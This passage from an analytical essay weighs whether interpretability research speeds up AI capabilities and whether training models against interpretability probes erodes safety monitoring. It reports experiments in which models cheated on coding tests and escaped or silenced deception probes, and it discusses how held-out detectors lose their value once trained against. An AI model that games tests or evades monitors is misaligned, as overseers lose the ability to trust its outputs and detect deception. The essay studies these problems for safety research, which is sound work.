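If *T* = 5 and *r* = 3, a finding that improves efficiency by 10% shortens the time left for safety research by 32 days. It makes up for this loss if it speeds up safety research by just 1.8%. A finding that improves efficiency tenfold would have to speed up safety research by 72%. If only three years were left, it would have to make safety research more than three times as fast.

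Small performance gains are therefore easy to justify if the work is at all useful for safety, and large ones become harder to justify as dangerous systems get closer. The calculation assumes that a year of safety work is equally valuable whenever it happens. If researchers learn most from the last models before the dangerous ones, and the discovery mainly shortens the time before those last models exist, then it does less harm to safety.

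The calculation also applies to performance work that has no use for safety. In that case *b* is zero, so any lost time is a net loss, however small. A company that uses interpretability only to make its chatbot cheaper cannot justify this work by the safety benefits of other people's probes, but it can still argue that its competitors would have found the same saving within weeks.

### Does useful insight always come with capability gains?

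Lucius Bushnaq, who gave an opinion for *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, doubts that researchers can choose projects with a large *b* and a small *g*. He thinks that people's ability to align a network and their ability to improve it both grow roughly in proportion to how well they understand it. In his view, neural network theory doesn't divide into one branch for making strong AI and another for aiming it, just as quantum mechanics doesn't divide into one branch for bombs and another for reactors. Some insights may help one purpose a little more than the other, but he expects people to learn which ones only years after publication.

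He thinks alignment would probably require researchers to understand language models well enough to write one by hand in C, without any numerical optimisation, that performs about as well as GPT-2. He sees a high risk that such knowledge would lead to massive capability improvements, because people found today's architectures mostly by poorly informed guesswork and there is little sign that these are close to the limit of what the hardware and data allow. Segerie similarly argued that people could optimise a readable program with GPT-4's abilities in many ways, and that the program might be able to improve itself.

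Hobbhahn and Chan also thought that interpretability's effect on capabilities was probably proportional to its usefulness for alignment. In the same post, Nanda expected the two to be "pretty correlated" if researchers achieved the ambitious goal of really understanding a system, but he thought interpretability was far better on net than most capabilities work.

Strict proportionality would not by itself make the research harmful. If each project's performance gain is a fixed multiple of its safety benefit, *p* = *ks*, its score is *s* − *hks*, or *s*(1 − *hk*). Every project does harm if *hk* is greater than 1, but if *hk* is less than 1, every project does good and the biggest insights do the most. So someone can agree with Bushnaq that the two benefits are inseparable and still want as much interpretability research as possible.

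The objection is stronger if the performance benefits arrive before the safety benefits. Suppose engineers can start to improve architectures once they understand a third of a network, but nobody can build a trustworthy lie detector until they understand nearly all of it. For a long time, the research would bring dangerous systems closer without making them safer, and those systems might arrive before the safety benefits did. Soares worries about this possibility, and Bushnaq's standard makes it easy to imagine, since someone could notice a way to make a language model faster without being able to write a whole one by hand.

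The safety and capability benefits so far don't look proportional. Researchers learned something about safety from the sleeper-agent detector and from steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 during its audit, and neither made a model more capable. The account of induction heads contributed to H3 but to none of these audits. Bushnaq's claim, however, is about a level of understanding that nobody has reached, so a few modest results can't refute or confirm it. In 2023 he thought interpretability delivered almost no insight into networks, and that its tools were therefore "quite safe" but not much help with alignment.

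His argument depends heavily on the assumption that current architectures are far from the limit of efficiency. If people wrote an equivalent of GPT-2 by hand, the danger would come from what they could build next, not from the equivalent itself, since GPT-2 dates from 2019. If trial and error has already captured most of the available efficiency, their next model would be readable but hardly better than the unreadable ones.

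A commenter under Soares's post suggested that interpretability might become more important to developers as models grow, because each experiment with a new architecture costs more and developers may have to look elsewhere for ideas. This could happen, but developers can still test most ideas on small models first, as Fu and colleagues did with H3.

Another commenter claimed that effective alignment research is capabilities research almost by definition, because the ability to steer a powerful system is itself a powerful capability. If "capability" includes being steerable, then interpretability that works will increase capabilities. But that doesn't necessarily mean dangerous systems will arrive sooner. A hospital assistant that reliably follows its instructions is more useful than one that doesn't, but it brings more powerful systems closer only indirectly, for instance by earning extra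 revenue that its developer can spend on training.

### Rare, large discoveries

Hobbhahn and Chan think a few findings account for most of the impact. They point to the original Transformer paper, which probably had major consequences for all of AI, while most papers have almost none. They warn that a researcher who has published five minor results without causing harm should not conclude that a major one will be harmless too.

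Suppose that one interpretability project in 200 leads to a tenfold gain in efficiency and the other 199 lead to none. The chance that 50 projects in a row turn out harmless is 0.995⁵⁰, or about 78%. We should therefore expect a clean record whether or not the danger is real. If *r* is 3, the average loss of time is 2.1 years divided by 200, or about four days per project, all of it due to the one project that produces the gain.

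Hobbhahn and Chan add that the benefits are equally lopsided, which makes the argument hard to use in practice. The exception they have in mind is a breakthrough on superposition, which could bring large gains in both safety and capabilities. They thought a sparse coding scheme was less likely to advance capabilities than a fundamental insight into Transformers that let people decode overlapping features everywhere in the network. Sparse autoencoders are a sparse coding scheme, and their weak steering results on AxBench fit the prediction.

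### A small field beside a large one

Many researchers think the worry is misplaced because so few people work on interpretability and so many on capabilities. A published finding might speed up the small field by several per cent and the large one by almost nothing. One commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post called this the first-order consideration and everything else in the post fairly minor. The commenter also thought that people who aren't specifically trying to advance capabilities probably won't, since getting more out of training is hard and many people are already trying.

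A second commenter gave the nuclear physicists who studied fission as a counterexample, since they were not working on weapons either. The commenter thought norms about what to publish could change the speed of capabilities research by around 10%. If so, those norms would shift the arrival of a dangerous system five years away by about five and a half months, far more than any known interpretability finding has.

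Neither commenter had data. They ended up arguing about articles by the prominent interpretability researcher Chris Olah, which many university courses use. The second commenter thought the articles made people better engineers, while the first thought courses used them because they were interesting and well presented. They offered each other odds on whether good machine learning engineers, if surveyed, would put any of Olah's articles among the ten best things to read.

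The field's small size ordinarily limits its total influence, which is a good reason to ignore the capability effects of a typical circuit analysis. But a single paper with a discovery on the scale of the Transformer would have a large effect, however few people worked in the field.

Withdrawing safety researchers from interpretability might not remove the risk. Shovelain and Mckernon observe that companies have their own reasons to improve interpretability, and might do so less cautiously if safety-minded researchers left. But they suspect that commercial researchers already vastly outnumber safety researchers, so their leaving would make little difference to interpretability, and they could do a lot of good in another area of safety.

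### Would the gains produce more understandable models?

A capability gain does less harm if the resulting models are easier to inspect. Hobbhahn and Chan imagine a breakthrough that makes Transformers cheaper and more interpretable, and suggest that a world with such models might be better than one in which developers reach the same level through scale and trial and error. They acknowledge that other developers would quickly combine or modify the new architecture by trial and error, making it less interpretable again. A commenter argued that someone can build a powerful AI out of components that people understand without anyone understanding the AI as a whole.

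A reader commenting on Soares's post compared two possible worlds five years from now. In the first, capabilities are six months further ahead, but everyone who trains a model has and uses good software for inspecting it. In the second, capabilities are six months behind and the software doesn't exist. The reader preferred the first. If safety researchers have five years and lose six months of it, the tools would have to make their research about 11% more productive to make up for the loss, which seems a low bar if everyone really did use them.

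The reader also thought secrecy would do more damage than Soares allowed. Tools become good through thousands of small changes by the people who use them, as cars and programming libraries did, and a closed group has too few users for that.

The best-documented cases, H3, Hyena and Mamba, are less encouraging. These architectures drew on induction heads and were designed to be fast and accurate, but nobody claimed they would be easier to understand. Interpretability researchers had worked mostly on Transformers, so they had to start again with Mamba. If Mamba had replaced the Transformer, safety researchers would have lost some of their tools as well as time.

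### The defender's advantage

Marius Hobbhahn (2022), in *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability*, borrowed from biosecurity the idea that some research helps attackers more than defenders. A scientist who makes a virus more dangerous to develop a vaccine has certainly created the more dangerous virus, but may not succeed with the vaccine. Broad-spectrum vaccines, protective equipment and ventilation, by contrast, protect people against many viruses without helping anyone make one.

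Hobbhahn thinks many forms of interpretability resemble the protective equipment. If a tool shows that a model is dangerous, its developer can act immediately, for example by turning the model off. To make the model more capable, the developer would still have to work out an improvement, even if the tool made that easier. Researchers can apply interpretability to models of any size, so they don't need to create a more dangerous one to study. They can also use it during training, before deployment.

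He also thinks interpretability is close to necessary for alignment but not for capabilities. Developers can improve a model's score by trial and error, but to find out whether it learned the right concept, they will eventually have to look inside it, particularly if it might be deceptive.

Hobbhahn says safety benefits come directly and capability benefits take extra work, whereas Segerie argued that capability benefits come more easily because developers can measure them. Each is right about a different kind of finding. An auditor can act straight away on the reading from a detector for a known fault, but the detector is of little use to a developer who wants a stronger model. Segerie's point is more convincing for insights into how networks compute. Fu and colleagues could check whether their new layer worked by measuring perplexity, but there is no equivalent measure of whether a new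 design is less likely to deceive its users.

The comparison with biosecurity also has a limit that Hobbhahn doesn't discuss. People who defend against viruses are working against an attacker or a disease, and can hope to keep dangerous knowledge from people who would misuse it. In AI, the same company often does both safety and capabilities research, so a finding gives defenders an advantage only if the company chooses to use it defensively.

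Hobbhahn limits his claim to some interpretability research. He thinks general methods such as circuits have a clearer advantage than a deep understanding of one specific phenomenon, and he expects the advantage to disappear when people understand a system well enough to improve it but don't understand why it improved. His example is scaling laws, the kind of research Shovelain and Mckernon used to illustrate the danger. His argument about detectors is therefore compatible with their argument about Chinchilla.

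### Effects too diffuse to forecast

Hobbhahn also cited Nanda's analysis of *grokking*, in which a network that has memorised its training data suddenly begins to generalise after much more training. He saw some chance that the analysis would improve capabilities in the long run, because other people might use it to understand fast generalisation and then change their training methods so that models learn more quickly. He still thought Nanda had been right to publish it.

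Replying to Hobbhahn's post, Nanda wrote that his grokking work was the kind of interpretability that worried him least, because it dealt with toy models far from the frontier. If it ever did lead to an advance, he expected that to happen indirectly, through new science or through people getting excited about the field, which made the effect extremely hard to model. He thought the modest benefits for alignment strongly outweighed such effects. In his 2023 opinion for Hobbhahn and Chan, he wrote that worrying about indirect acceleration was too hard and paralysing to be worthwhile. He preferred to ask whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher without adding to anyone's understanding of models.

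An effect can be hard to forecast and still be large. H3 would have been hard to predict when the induction-heads paper was published. But safety benefits are hard to forecast too, and a researcher who refuses to count unpredictable benefits should not count unpredictable harms either. The dual-use objection gives no practical guidance on a project with only vague connections to benefits or harms. It is more useful when somebody can already describe the resulting product, such as a faster architecture.

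### Does the weak record still reassure?

These replies are reassuring largely because interpretability has done little for capabilities so far. Hobbhahn and Chan warned in 2023 that this might only be because the field was too far behind the state of the art to be useful, and that it could change once the field caught up. On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, published an essay claiming that the field was much closer to catching up than most people thought.

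Cammarata argued that neural networks look opaque largely because researchers have used bad tools and too little imagination. His main example is a neuron in an early image-recognition model that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had long treated it as proof that networks pack unrelated concepts together. The Hindustan Times reports that he now thinks the neuron detects pointed shapes. It also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

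Cammarata makes a similar argument about language models. *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (IBTimes UK, 2026) describes a neuron that responds to "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He calls this *recursive generalisation*. He says a neuron acquires related meanings during training, much as a tree grows branches, and a person who sees only the ends of the branches may mistake them for unrelated concepts.

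He gives figures for two language models:

| Model | Share of neurons Cammarata considers understandable |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, in 2023 | 1.7% interpreted |
| GPT-2 XL, in 2026 | About 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning |
| Qwen3-32B, in 2026 | About 90% of neuron poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained |

A *pole* is one of the two directions, positive or negative, in which a neuron can be active. The rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a fair measure of progress, because it compares different models. The two figures for GPT-2 XL, which has 307,200 neurons, are a better comparison. A random sample of 500 gives the second figure to within about four percentage points, so the definition is a bigger problem than the sample size. If "one main meaning" is an easier standard than the one used for the 2023 figure, some of the increase comes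 from the change in standard.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found some independent reason to look at neurons again. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they showed that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, and they used this to trace circuits through the neurons. If that is right, researchers may not need a separate network to break a model into usable parts, but the result doesn't establish whether each part has a single meaning.

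IBTimes UK quotes Nanda as calling the essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks it defines single-meaning neurons too loosely, and several of its examples still look to him like neurons with several meanings. He also doubts that understanding single neurons could guarantee a complete picture. In the Hindustan Times, he suggests that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when active together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and a dangerous plan could involve many more than two neurons at once.

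Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, also rejected the essay's conclusions, but an OpenAI employee thought people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history. Cammarata calls his account a working hypothesis and the audit of Qwen preliminary, and a technical companion paper is still to come. He helped establish the older view he now criticises, so he isn't defending a long-held position. But he works for a company that sells interpretability and was valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026.

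If Cammarata is right, the record up to 2025 comes from a period when researchers could read very little of a network, so it is weak evidence about a period when they can read most of it. Anyone who relied on that record to dismiss the dual-use objection would need a new argument. If Nanda is right, the field is roughly where it was, and the record remains a reasonable guide to the near future. But the large safety benefits that would justify a large risk are also still far away.

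Neither news report mentions anyone objecting that the finding could speed up capabilities. By the criteria of 2023, somebody might have, because Cammarata worked alongside modern AI tools, and Shovelain and Mckernon had singled out interpretability done by AI systems as especially dangerous. But Cammarata's results so far are mostly labels, such as "pointed shapes", which don't show anyone how to build a better network.

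On his account, one feared discovery may even be less likely. If networks mostly don't pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, there is less superposition to solve and less reason to expect the tenfold saving Hobbhahn and Chan imagined.

The essay also makes Bushnaq's claim testable. If his proportional relationship holds and researchers can now understand most of a language model's neurons, substantial improvements in capability should follow. H3 appeared within a year of the induction heads paper, so a few years without a comparable result would count against the claim, provided that Cammarata's figures hold under a stricter definition.

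## Training models on interpretability signals, and what that does to the signals

The dual-use objection is that performance gains do harm by bringing dangerous systems sooner. Performance work can also conflict with safety without speeding up their arrival. If a developer uses a held-out check, such as the sleeper-agent detector, to train a better product, the check may no longer work for safety auditors.

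### From a reading to a reward

Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to invent fewer facts and has a probe that estimates, from the model's activations, the probability *q* that a claim is false. To train with the probe, the developer turns its score into a reward, such as 1 − *q*. The model writes several answers to each question, and *reinforcement learning* makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely in future:

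change in parameters ∝ (reward − average reward) × ∇ log P(answer)

Here, moving the parameters in the direction ∇ log P(answer) makes that answer more likely. If three answers have *q* values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, their rewards are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and the average is 0.5. The update makes the first answer more likely and the third less likely, and the second has no effect on the update. The developer repeats this over thousands of questions.

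The probe's score enters the formula only as a number. A developer could instead backpropagate through the probe, which means calculating how each parameter affects the score and changing the parameters to lower it directly. Most researchers consider this riskier.

Training changes the model after the developer has fitted the probe to it. A lower average score may then mean that the model makes fewer false claims, or that the score no longer tracks false claims as well. Models can come to satisfy a detector without changing the behaviour it was built to detect, and the developer can't tell from the score alone whether this has happened.

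### What a held-out check is worth

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives a numerical example of the problem. Suppose developers have a list of training ideas, and a random idea produces an aligned model 10% of the time. They also have a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. Of 1,000 models, 100 are aligned and 90 of those pass, while 900 are misaligned and 90 of those pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned.

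Developers get that 50% chance of alignment if they run the test only after training, discard any model that fails, and try another idea. They have to train between five and six models, on average, for each one that passes. If they build the test into the training objective instead, every model may pass, but the post estimates that the chance of alignment would stay at about 10%.

The 50% follows from the assumptions by Bayes' rule, but the 10% is a judgement, as the author admits. It relies on the assumption that a misaligned model needs only a tiny change to pass. If passing were much harder, training on the test might produce more aligned models. Saving the test for evaluation also helps less when the test is weak. If 1% of models are aligned and are twice as likely to pass as the others, a pass raises the chance of alignment to about 2%.

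A test kept for the end still exerts weak pressure, because it affects which model the developers release and they learn something from each failure. Choosing a model that passes a test with an 18% pass rate applies about 2.5 bits of selection (log₂(1/0.18)), whereas reinforcement learning uses the probe's score on every answer in the training run.

### "The most forbidden technique"

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls training on interpretability "the most forbidden technique". He says developers should train only on a model's final output, never on the method that produced it or the tools they use to analyse that method. Developers need those tools to detect when the model is misbehaving, and he expects them to lose that ability quickly if they train on the tools' results.

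Steven Byrnes, in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), quotes a similar warning that Eliezer Yudkowsky gave in 2022. Byrnes thinks both men are right about language models, but he makes an exception for a different design. People feel pleased when they merely believe that a distant friend is happy, so he infers that the brain's reward system reads beliefs. In his account, the reward then changes what a person wants without directly changing those beliefs. Language models lack this separation. Byrnes later wrote in a correction that even in his design, the reward could favour behaviour that the detector happened to miss.

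In *themanxloiner's shortform*, a 2026 LessWrong thread, one commenter described Goodfire as a lab whose whole offering was to measure misalignment with interpretability and then train against the measurement, and expected this to make interpretability harder. The companies building the most powerful models have the greatest need for tests that nobody has trained on. If they buy a method that trains on those tests, they see the better product immediately, but may not discover that an audit has become unreliable until something goes wrong.

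The same commenter strongly favoured research to measure the damage, and worried that a company with money at stake might be slow to respond to bad results.

### Choosing what a model learns

Goodfire calls its programme *intentional design*. Its chief scientist, Thomas McGrath, described the programme in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026). He writes that developers currently train a model, evaluate it, adjust the data and train again, hoping that their evaluations catch everything they care about. He wants them to see what the model would learn from each piece of data, and to choose which of those things it learns.

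His example is a text in which a model does basic maths while talking like a pirate. If developers train on many such texts, the model improves at maths but also starts to talk like a pirate all the time. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire calculates a score for each sparse-autoencoder feature:

score of feature *i* = average over tokens of *a*ᵢ × (*f*ᵢ · *g*)

Here *a*ᵢ is the feature's activity at a token, *f*ᵢ is its direction, and *g* is the gradient with respect to the model's activations there. The scores indicate which features the update would affect most. In the example, these include features for pirate speech and one for transitional phrases beginning with "So", which has little to do with either lesson. If a user complains about the pirate speech, the developer can keep the part of the update that teaches maths and leave out the rest.

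McGrath distinguishes this from penalising whatever a detector finds. A penalty opposes something the model is still learning from the data. He says even deleting the pirate directions from each update eventually fails. Under his principle of "not fighting backprop" (backpropagation, the procedure that computes the gradients), developers should leave the model an acceptable way to fit the data.

Neel Nanda, who has worked on similar methods, gives a reason this might work. If a model can do well on a task only by defeating the developer's intervention, the intervention has to be very robust. But if the model can also do well by learning what the developer wanted, the intervention only has to be harder to defeat than that is to learn. He says that experiments with one such method, concept ablation fine-tuning, support this to some extent.

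The distinction is reasonable, but it depends on how much of an update people can identify. A developer can't leave out a lesson that no feature represents, or one whose feature has the wrong label. McGrath calls the pirate calculation "somewhat hacky" and says that simpler methods could solve the same problem. He also names published methods that inspired Goodfire's work, but doesn't describe a selection algorithm of Goodfire's own.

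### The hallucination experiment

Goodfire's main published experiment, *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), did not test this kind of selection. It used probe scores as rewards, with a precaution meant to keep them meaningful.

Prasad and colleagues trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, on questions requiring long factual answers in subjects such as biology, law and history. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro searched the web and labelled the claims in Gemma's answers as supported or hallucinated. The researchers then trained two monitoring probes, one to find the claims in an answer and the other to estimate the probability that each claim was hallucinated.

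When the monitor flags a claim, Gemma decides in a separate context whether to maintain, retract or correct it. If an answer gives the wrong year for a treaty, for instance, Gemma can admit that it isn't sure or supply another year. Prasad and colleagues trained one more probe to score retractions and another to score corrections. They calculated the reward as a product:

reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

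The original Gemma scored legibility and relevance. The reward multiplied these two scores by the probe score, so a garbled correction earned little even if its probe score was high.

As a precaution, the researchers fed the trained model's text to a frozen copy of the original model and ran the reward probes on the copy's activations. Changes to the trained model's activations could therefore affect the reward only by changing the text it wrote.

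After 360 training steps, the complete system hallucinated 58% less than the original model. This figure includes the effects of the monitor and of a procedure that generated 32 possible responses to each flagged claim and used the probes to choose one.

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model hallucinates less without any help | 10 |
| The rest of the answer improves after corrections appear in it | 35 |
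| The corrections and retractions resolve hallucinations | 13 |
| Total | 58 |

Goodfire's *Large Language Models* page advertises the 58% reduction as the result of using probes as training rewards. A customer could easily credit all of it to training, which alone accounts for only 10 points. Prasad and colleagues also gave the monitor to the original Gemma, without this training, and inserted the corrections into its answers. They describe the resulting reduction as comparable to the 31% that the trained system achieved when the corrections stayed outside its answers. A company worried about preserving its safety tests could therefore get a good part of the benefit without training on interpretability signals.

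Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps with probes cost about $3,818, while Prasad and colleagues estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,064. This difference gives developers who want better performance a strong financial reason to use probes in training.

### Side effects and the probes' accuracy

The training had little effect on the model's other abilities. Prasad and colleagues ran ten standard benchmarks before and after, and seven of the scores moved by 0.4 points or less. These three moved most:

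| Benchmark | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 69.2 | 67.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 26.3 | 27.3 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 72.3 | 73.0 |

The trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4, compared with 63.6), so it had not cut hallucinations by saying less. Gemini compared 1,000 pairs of answers and preferred the trained model's 50.9% of the time. The training improved reliability on one kind of task, with no sign of a general gain in capabilities.

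It is harder to tell whether the probes stayed accurate. McGrath writes that, surprisingly, the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model. Prasad and colleagues used the reward probes to choose the best of 32 responses, with activations from either the frozen copy or the trained model, and the success rates were essentially the same. This result suggests that the reward probes still ranked responses correctly, but it comes from a single training run.

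The monitoring probes never supplied a reward, so they were closer to a held-out check. Before training, the probe that classifies claims had an AUROC of 0.94 on validation data. In the trained model, 85% of the monitor's alarms were correct, but it caught only 56% of the hallucinations. These figures can't show whether the probes got worse, because AUROC covers every possible threshold, while the later figures use one fixed threshold and also include errors from the probe that finds the claims. Prasad and colleagues do not report the same test on the model before and after training, which would be needed to measure a decline.

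Gemini also labelled the data for the probes and graded the final results. If it made a systematic mistake, the probes could have learned it and Gemini would have missed it when grading, so Prasad and colleagues checked the labels by hand. They conclude that the frozen copy worked here because the desired behaviour was easier for the model to learn than evading the probe, but they accept that this might change with further training.

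Other researchers have used frozen detectors. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) describes a system that uses signals from a model's attention heads to reward several cooperating AI agents. The component that computes the reward stayed fixed throughout training so that its calibration would not change.

### Experiments on deception

Hallucination may be an easy case, because a model can nearly always earn a good reward honestly by admitting that it doesn't know. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026) reviews experiments on behaviour closer to what safety auditors look for. The most informative is *The Obfuscation Atlas*, in which Taufeeque and colleagues trained models to write short programs. The models could see the test case used to score them, so they could cheat by writing a program that passed it without solving the problem.

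Taufeeque and colleagues used probes for deception in general, trained on examples from outside programming. The probes had an AUROC of about 0.99 before the model went through reinforcement learning and between 0.38 and 0.66 afterwards, where 0.5 is chance. This was ordinary reinforcement learning, with no penalty for a high probe score. The blogger bigsnarfdude (2026), in *The Probe Went Silent*, thinks the drop should worry anyone who builds safety monitors from probes.

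A check can therefore stop working even when developers keep it out of training. This weakens the case for the strictest form of Mowshowitz's rule, since following it would not have kept these probes working. Auditors also have to retest a probe on each new version of a model.

A new probe, trained on examples of cheating from the finished model, had an AUROC of 1.00. The information was still in the activations, but the old probes were reading the wrong direction. To train the new probe, the researchers needed to know which programs were cheating. An auditor looking for deception that nobody has yet caught would have no labeled examples to train on.

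Taufeeque and colleagues also tried training with a penalty based on the probe:

total reward = task reward − α × (probe score) − β × (distance from the original model)

When α and β were both large enough, all four models in the study became honest and passed as many tests as models trained with no incentive to cheat. With smaller penalties, some models kept cheating without triggering the probe. The penalty did not make the activations drift further than ordinary training had.

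The review describes two other studies. Ariaw and colleagues trained a model on programming problems while giving it access to the function that scored its answers. A penalty from a probe that was only about 80% accurate stopped the model from cheating in every run, although in a minority of runs it showed signs of evading the probe. Gupta and Jenner rewarded models for the behaviour that the probe was supposed to detect, so no honest answer could score well, and some of their probes failed. Together with the hallucination result, these studies suggest that training on a probe is safer when honest behaviour also earns a high reward. This offers little reassurance about the cases that worry safety researchers most, in which a model does better by deceiving people.

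### Nanda's case for more research

Nanda answered Goodfire's critics in 2026 by arguing that researchers should study training on interpretability before anyone rules it out. Safe models will have to behave well where people can't easily specify good behaviour. A developer may want to reward a model for doing the right thing for the right reason, and not because it knew somebody was watching. The model's answer could be identical in both cases, while its activations might differ. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026) calls training on interpretability the most promising path to alignment, because current methods only define what a good output is, but it also describes the approach as dangerous territory.

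Nanda also thinks the critics hold internals to a stricter standard than outputs. All training optimises an imperfect measure of what developers want, including training on a model's answers, which the critics accept. Critics usually reply that a developer who trains on answers can still check the internals, whereas one who trains on internals may have nothing left to check. Nanda responds that interpretability includes many tools, and training on one may leave the others intact. He doesn't claim to know how often that happens, which is why he wants the research.

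He is less worried when the probe stays fixed during training, because he expects that researchers can probably fit a new one afterwards. If developers keep refitting the probe as the model changes, they may end up with a model that no probe can read easily. Taufeeque and colleagues found that periodic refitting made little difference to whether their models became honest, but we can't infer from this how readable a model would be after a much longer run.

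The purpose of the training may also matter. Nanda guesses that using these methods purely for capabilities, such as teaching a model to write tidier code or adapt to a user's culture, would do little damage to audits. He is more concerned about using them to prevent cheating, which he counts as both safety and capabilities work, because this might make deception in general harder to detect. If he is right, the held-out-check argument is stronger against some safety work than against most performance work. He calls his view speculation, and the hallucination experiment doesn't test it, because Prasad and colleagues did not check whether deception probes still worked afterwards.

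He also questions how much developers have to lose. He knows of no lie detector that he trusts, and he regards Anthropic's use of interpretability in its published safety reports as experimental. That is a fair description of current tools, but much of the safety case rests on the hope of better ones, which will be less useful if companies are by then in the habit of training on interpretability signals.

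### Who would use these methods?

In the LessWrong thread, McGrath responded to the complaint about frontier developers by writing that he would endorse such techniques in a frontier training run only if somebody found a strong solution to the problem of training and testing with the same tools. He thought the leading AI companies were highly unlikely to be among Goodfire's main customers, because there are few of them, each would want exclusive rights, and any could copy the methods and stop paying.

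He would not rule out selling to them. Goodfire might want to offer them monitoring tools, he wrote, or a training method that had passed strict tests. He also mentioned techniques that help alignment and improve capabilities by a small, limited amount, such as reducing hallucinations. So his answer leaves Goodfire free to sell them roughly what Prasad and colleagues developed.

Nanda understood the essay as describing a research direction, not Goodfire's central business, and McGrath confirmed this. Another commenter disagreed, reporting that people who had worked with Goodfire called this research crucial to the company's sales pitches. The commenter also said that a frontier company could buy Goodfire, which would remove most of McGrath's commercial obstacles.

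Another reason Nanda expected slow adoption was that frontier companies would find it very inconvenient to add model internals to their training systems. Critics replied that a developer would need only days to set up a probe that runs over each finished answer and adds its score to the reward. Nanda conceded that this version would be only fairly annoying. In July 2026, Goodfire announced a private test version of Silico, a platform for training language models, and showed it reproducing the hallucination method. The method is therefore close to being a product, but nothing indicates that a frontier developer has used it.

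### Keeping some tools out of training

McGrath proposes training models with one set of interpretability tools and testing them with another. Training tools must use little computation because developers run them constantly. An audit happens once before release, so it can use far more. Developers might train with sparse autoencoders and audit with *activation oracles*, models that answer questions about another model's activations. He acknowledges that this is untested and that many current tools depend on the same assumptions about how networks represent concepts.

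Those shared assumptions limit how much a second tool can add. Suppose two tests each miss 10% of dangerous models. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of dangerous models pass both, but if they miss the same models, 10% do. A developer who trains on one test has to rely on the other, which at best still misses 10%, and misses more if training on the first test has also made the second less accurate.

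*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues that developers should decide separately for each measure whether to train on it or hold it in reserve, depending on where it is more useful. The review of deception experiments prefers training on probes to training on a model's written reasoning, because developers can hold back other probes that use different data and layers, whereas every monitor of written reasoning has to read the same text.

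As another safeguard, *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* suggests that developers run their safety evaluations on the version of the model from before any training on interpretability signals, and make that version as widely available as the new one. The evaluations would then use tools that nobody had used to train the model being tested. But they would cover only the old version, so they would miss any dangerous behaviour that appeared later.

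Researchers could settle much of this by experiment. They would take models with known bad habits, like the one in Marks's auditing game, and choose several methods that can detect those habits. After training against one method, they would measure how much the bad behaviour had decreased and how well the other methods detected what remained. If the behaviour largely disappeared and the other methods still worked, that would be good evidence for McGrath's division of tools. If the other methods failed too, developers would have to keep whole families of tools out of training. The experiment would also need control models given the same amount of ordinary training, because the deception probes in *The Obfuscation Atlas* failed without anyone training against them.

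## What to publish and what to keep private

A developer can keep a detector out of its own training runs, but once someone publishes the detector, any other developer can train against it. Anyone can also use a published explanation of how networks work to build a more capable one. A researcher who accepts some of the dual-use objection can therefore act on it when deciding whether to publish, because a finished result is easier to judge than an idea for a project.

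Publishing is hard to undo. As *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* points out, readers may have saved a post before its author deletes it, and someone who remembers the method can rebuild it. Hobbhahn and Chan think publication is clearly good as long as it doesn't advance capabilities more than alignment, though they admit this is often hard to predict. So they recommend *differential publishing*, which means showing riskier results to fewer people at first.

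### Four audiences

The smallest audience in Hobbhahn and Chan's scheme is a trusted group who receive a document and keep it confidential. A post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum reaches more people, and Hobbhahn and Chan think a larger share of readers there care about alignment than at any other public venue. Academics usually ignore a result until it is at least on arXiv, a public archive of research papers. Publishing at a leading conference brings the most prestige and the most mixed readership.

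They think most people who work on machine learning do not care about alignment, so a wider audience contains a larger share of readers who would use a finding to build better models. They also think most of the direct benefit for alignment comes from a fairly small community working on similar problems. Reaching everyone else brings vaguer benefits, such as new recruits, or personal ones, such as citations.

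Three hypothetical projects show how the scheme works. In one, a researcher builds a probe that detects when a model is hiding an answer it knows. Publishing the probe is unlikely to help anyone design a stronger model, but developers might then train against it until their models pass without becoming more honest. Hobbhahn and Chan add that future models may be trained on internet descriptions of such tests, because no filter on their training data is likely to be perfect. The researcher could present the method and its error rates at a conference and keep a second probe, fitted to different data, private for audits.

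Suppose a researcher works out how a small language model matches opening and closing brackets. Hobbhahn and Chan consider another example of a familiar kind of finding very low risk, so presenting it at a conference is fine. But the induction head was also a circuit, and it helped inspire the H3 architecture. Olsson and colleagues had connected induction heads to in-context learning, an ability that designers wanted to reproduce. The bracket circuit would need more thought before publication only if it explained a similarly useful ability.

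The last project produces a general theory of how networks store features. Hobbhahn and Chan worry most about foundational results like this, because they could lead to major changes in architecture or training. Under their scheme, the researcher first shares the theory in a private document with a few experienced people, who consider whether it suggests a more efficient network. They may be unable to tell without trying to design one, which is itself capabilities research. If they find nothing worrying, the researcher can show it to more people. Cammarata's claims about neurons amount to a theory of this kind, and he published them in an essay.

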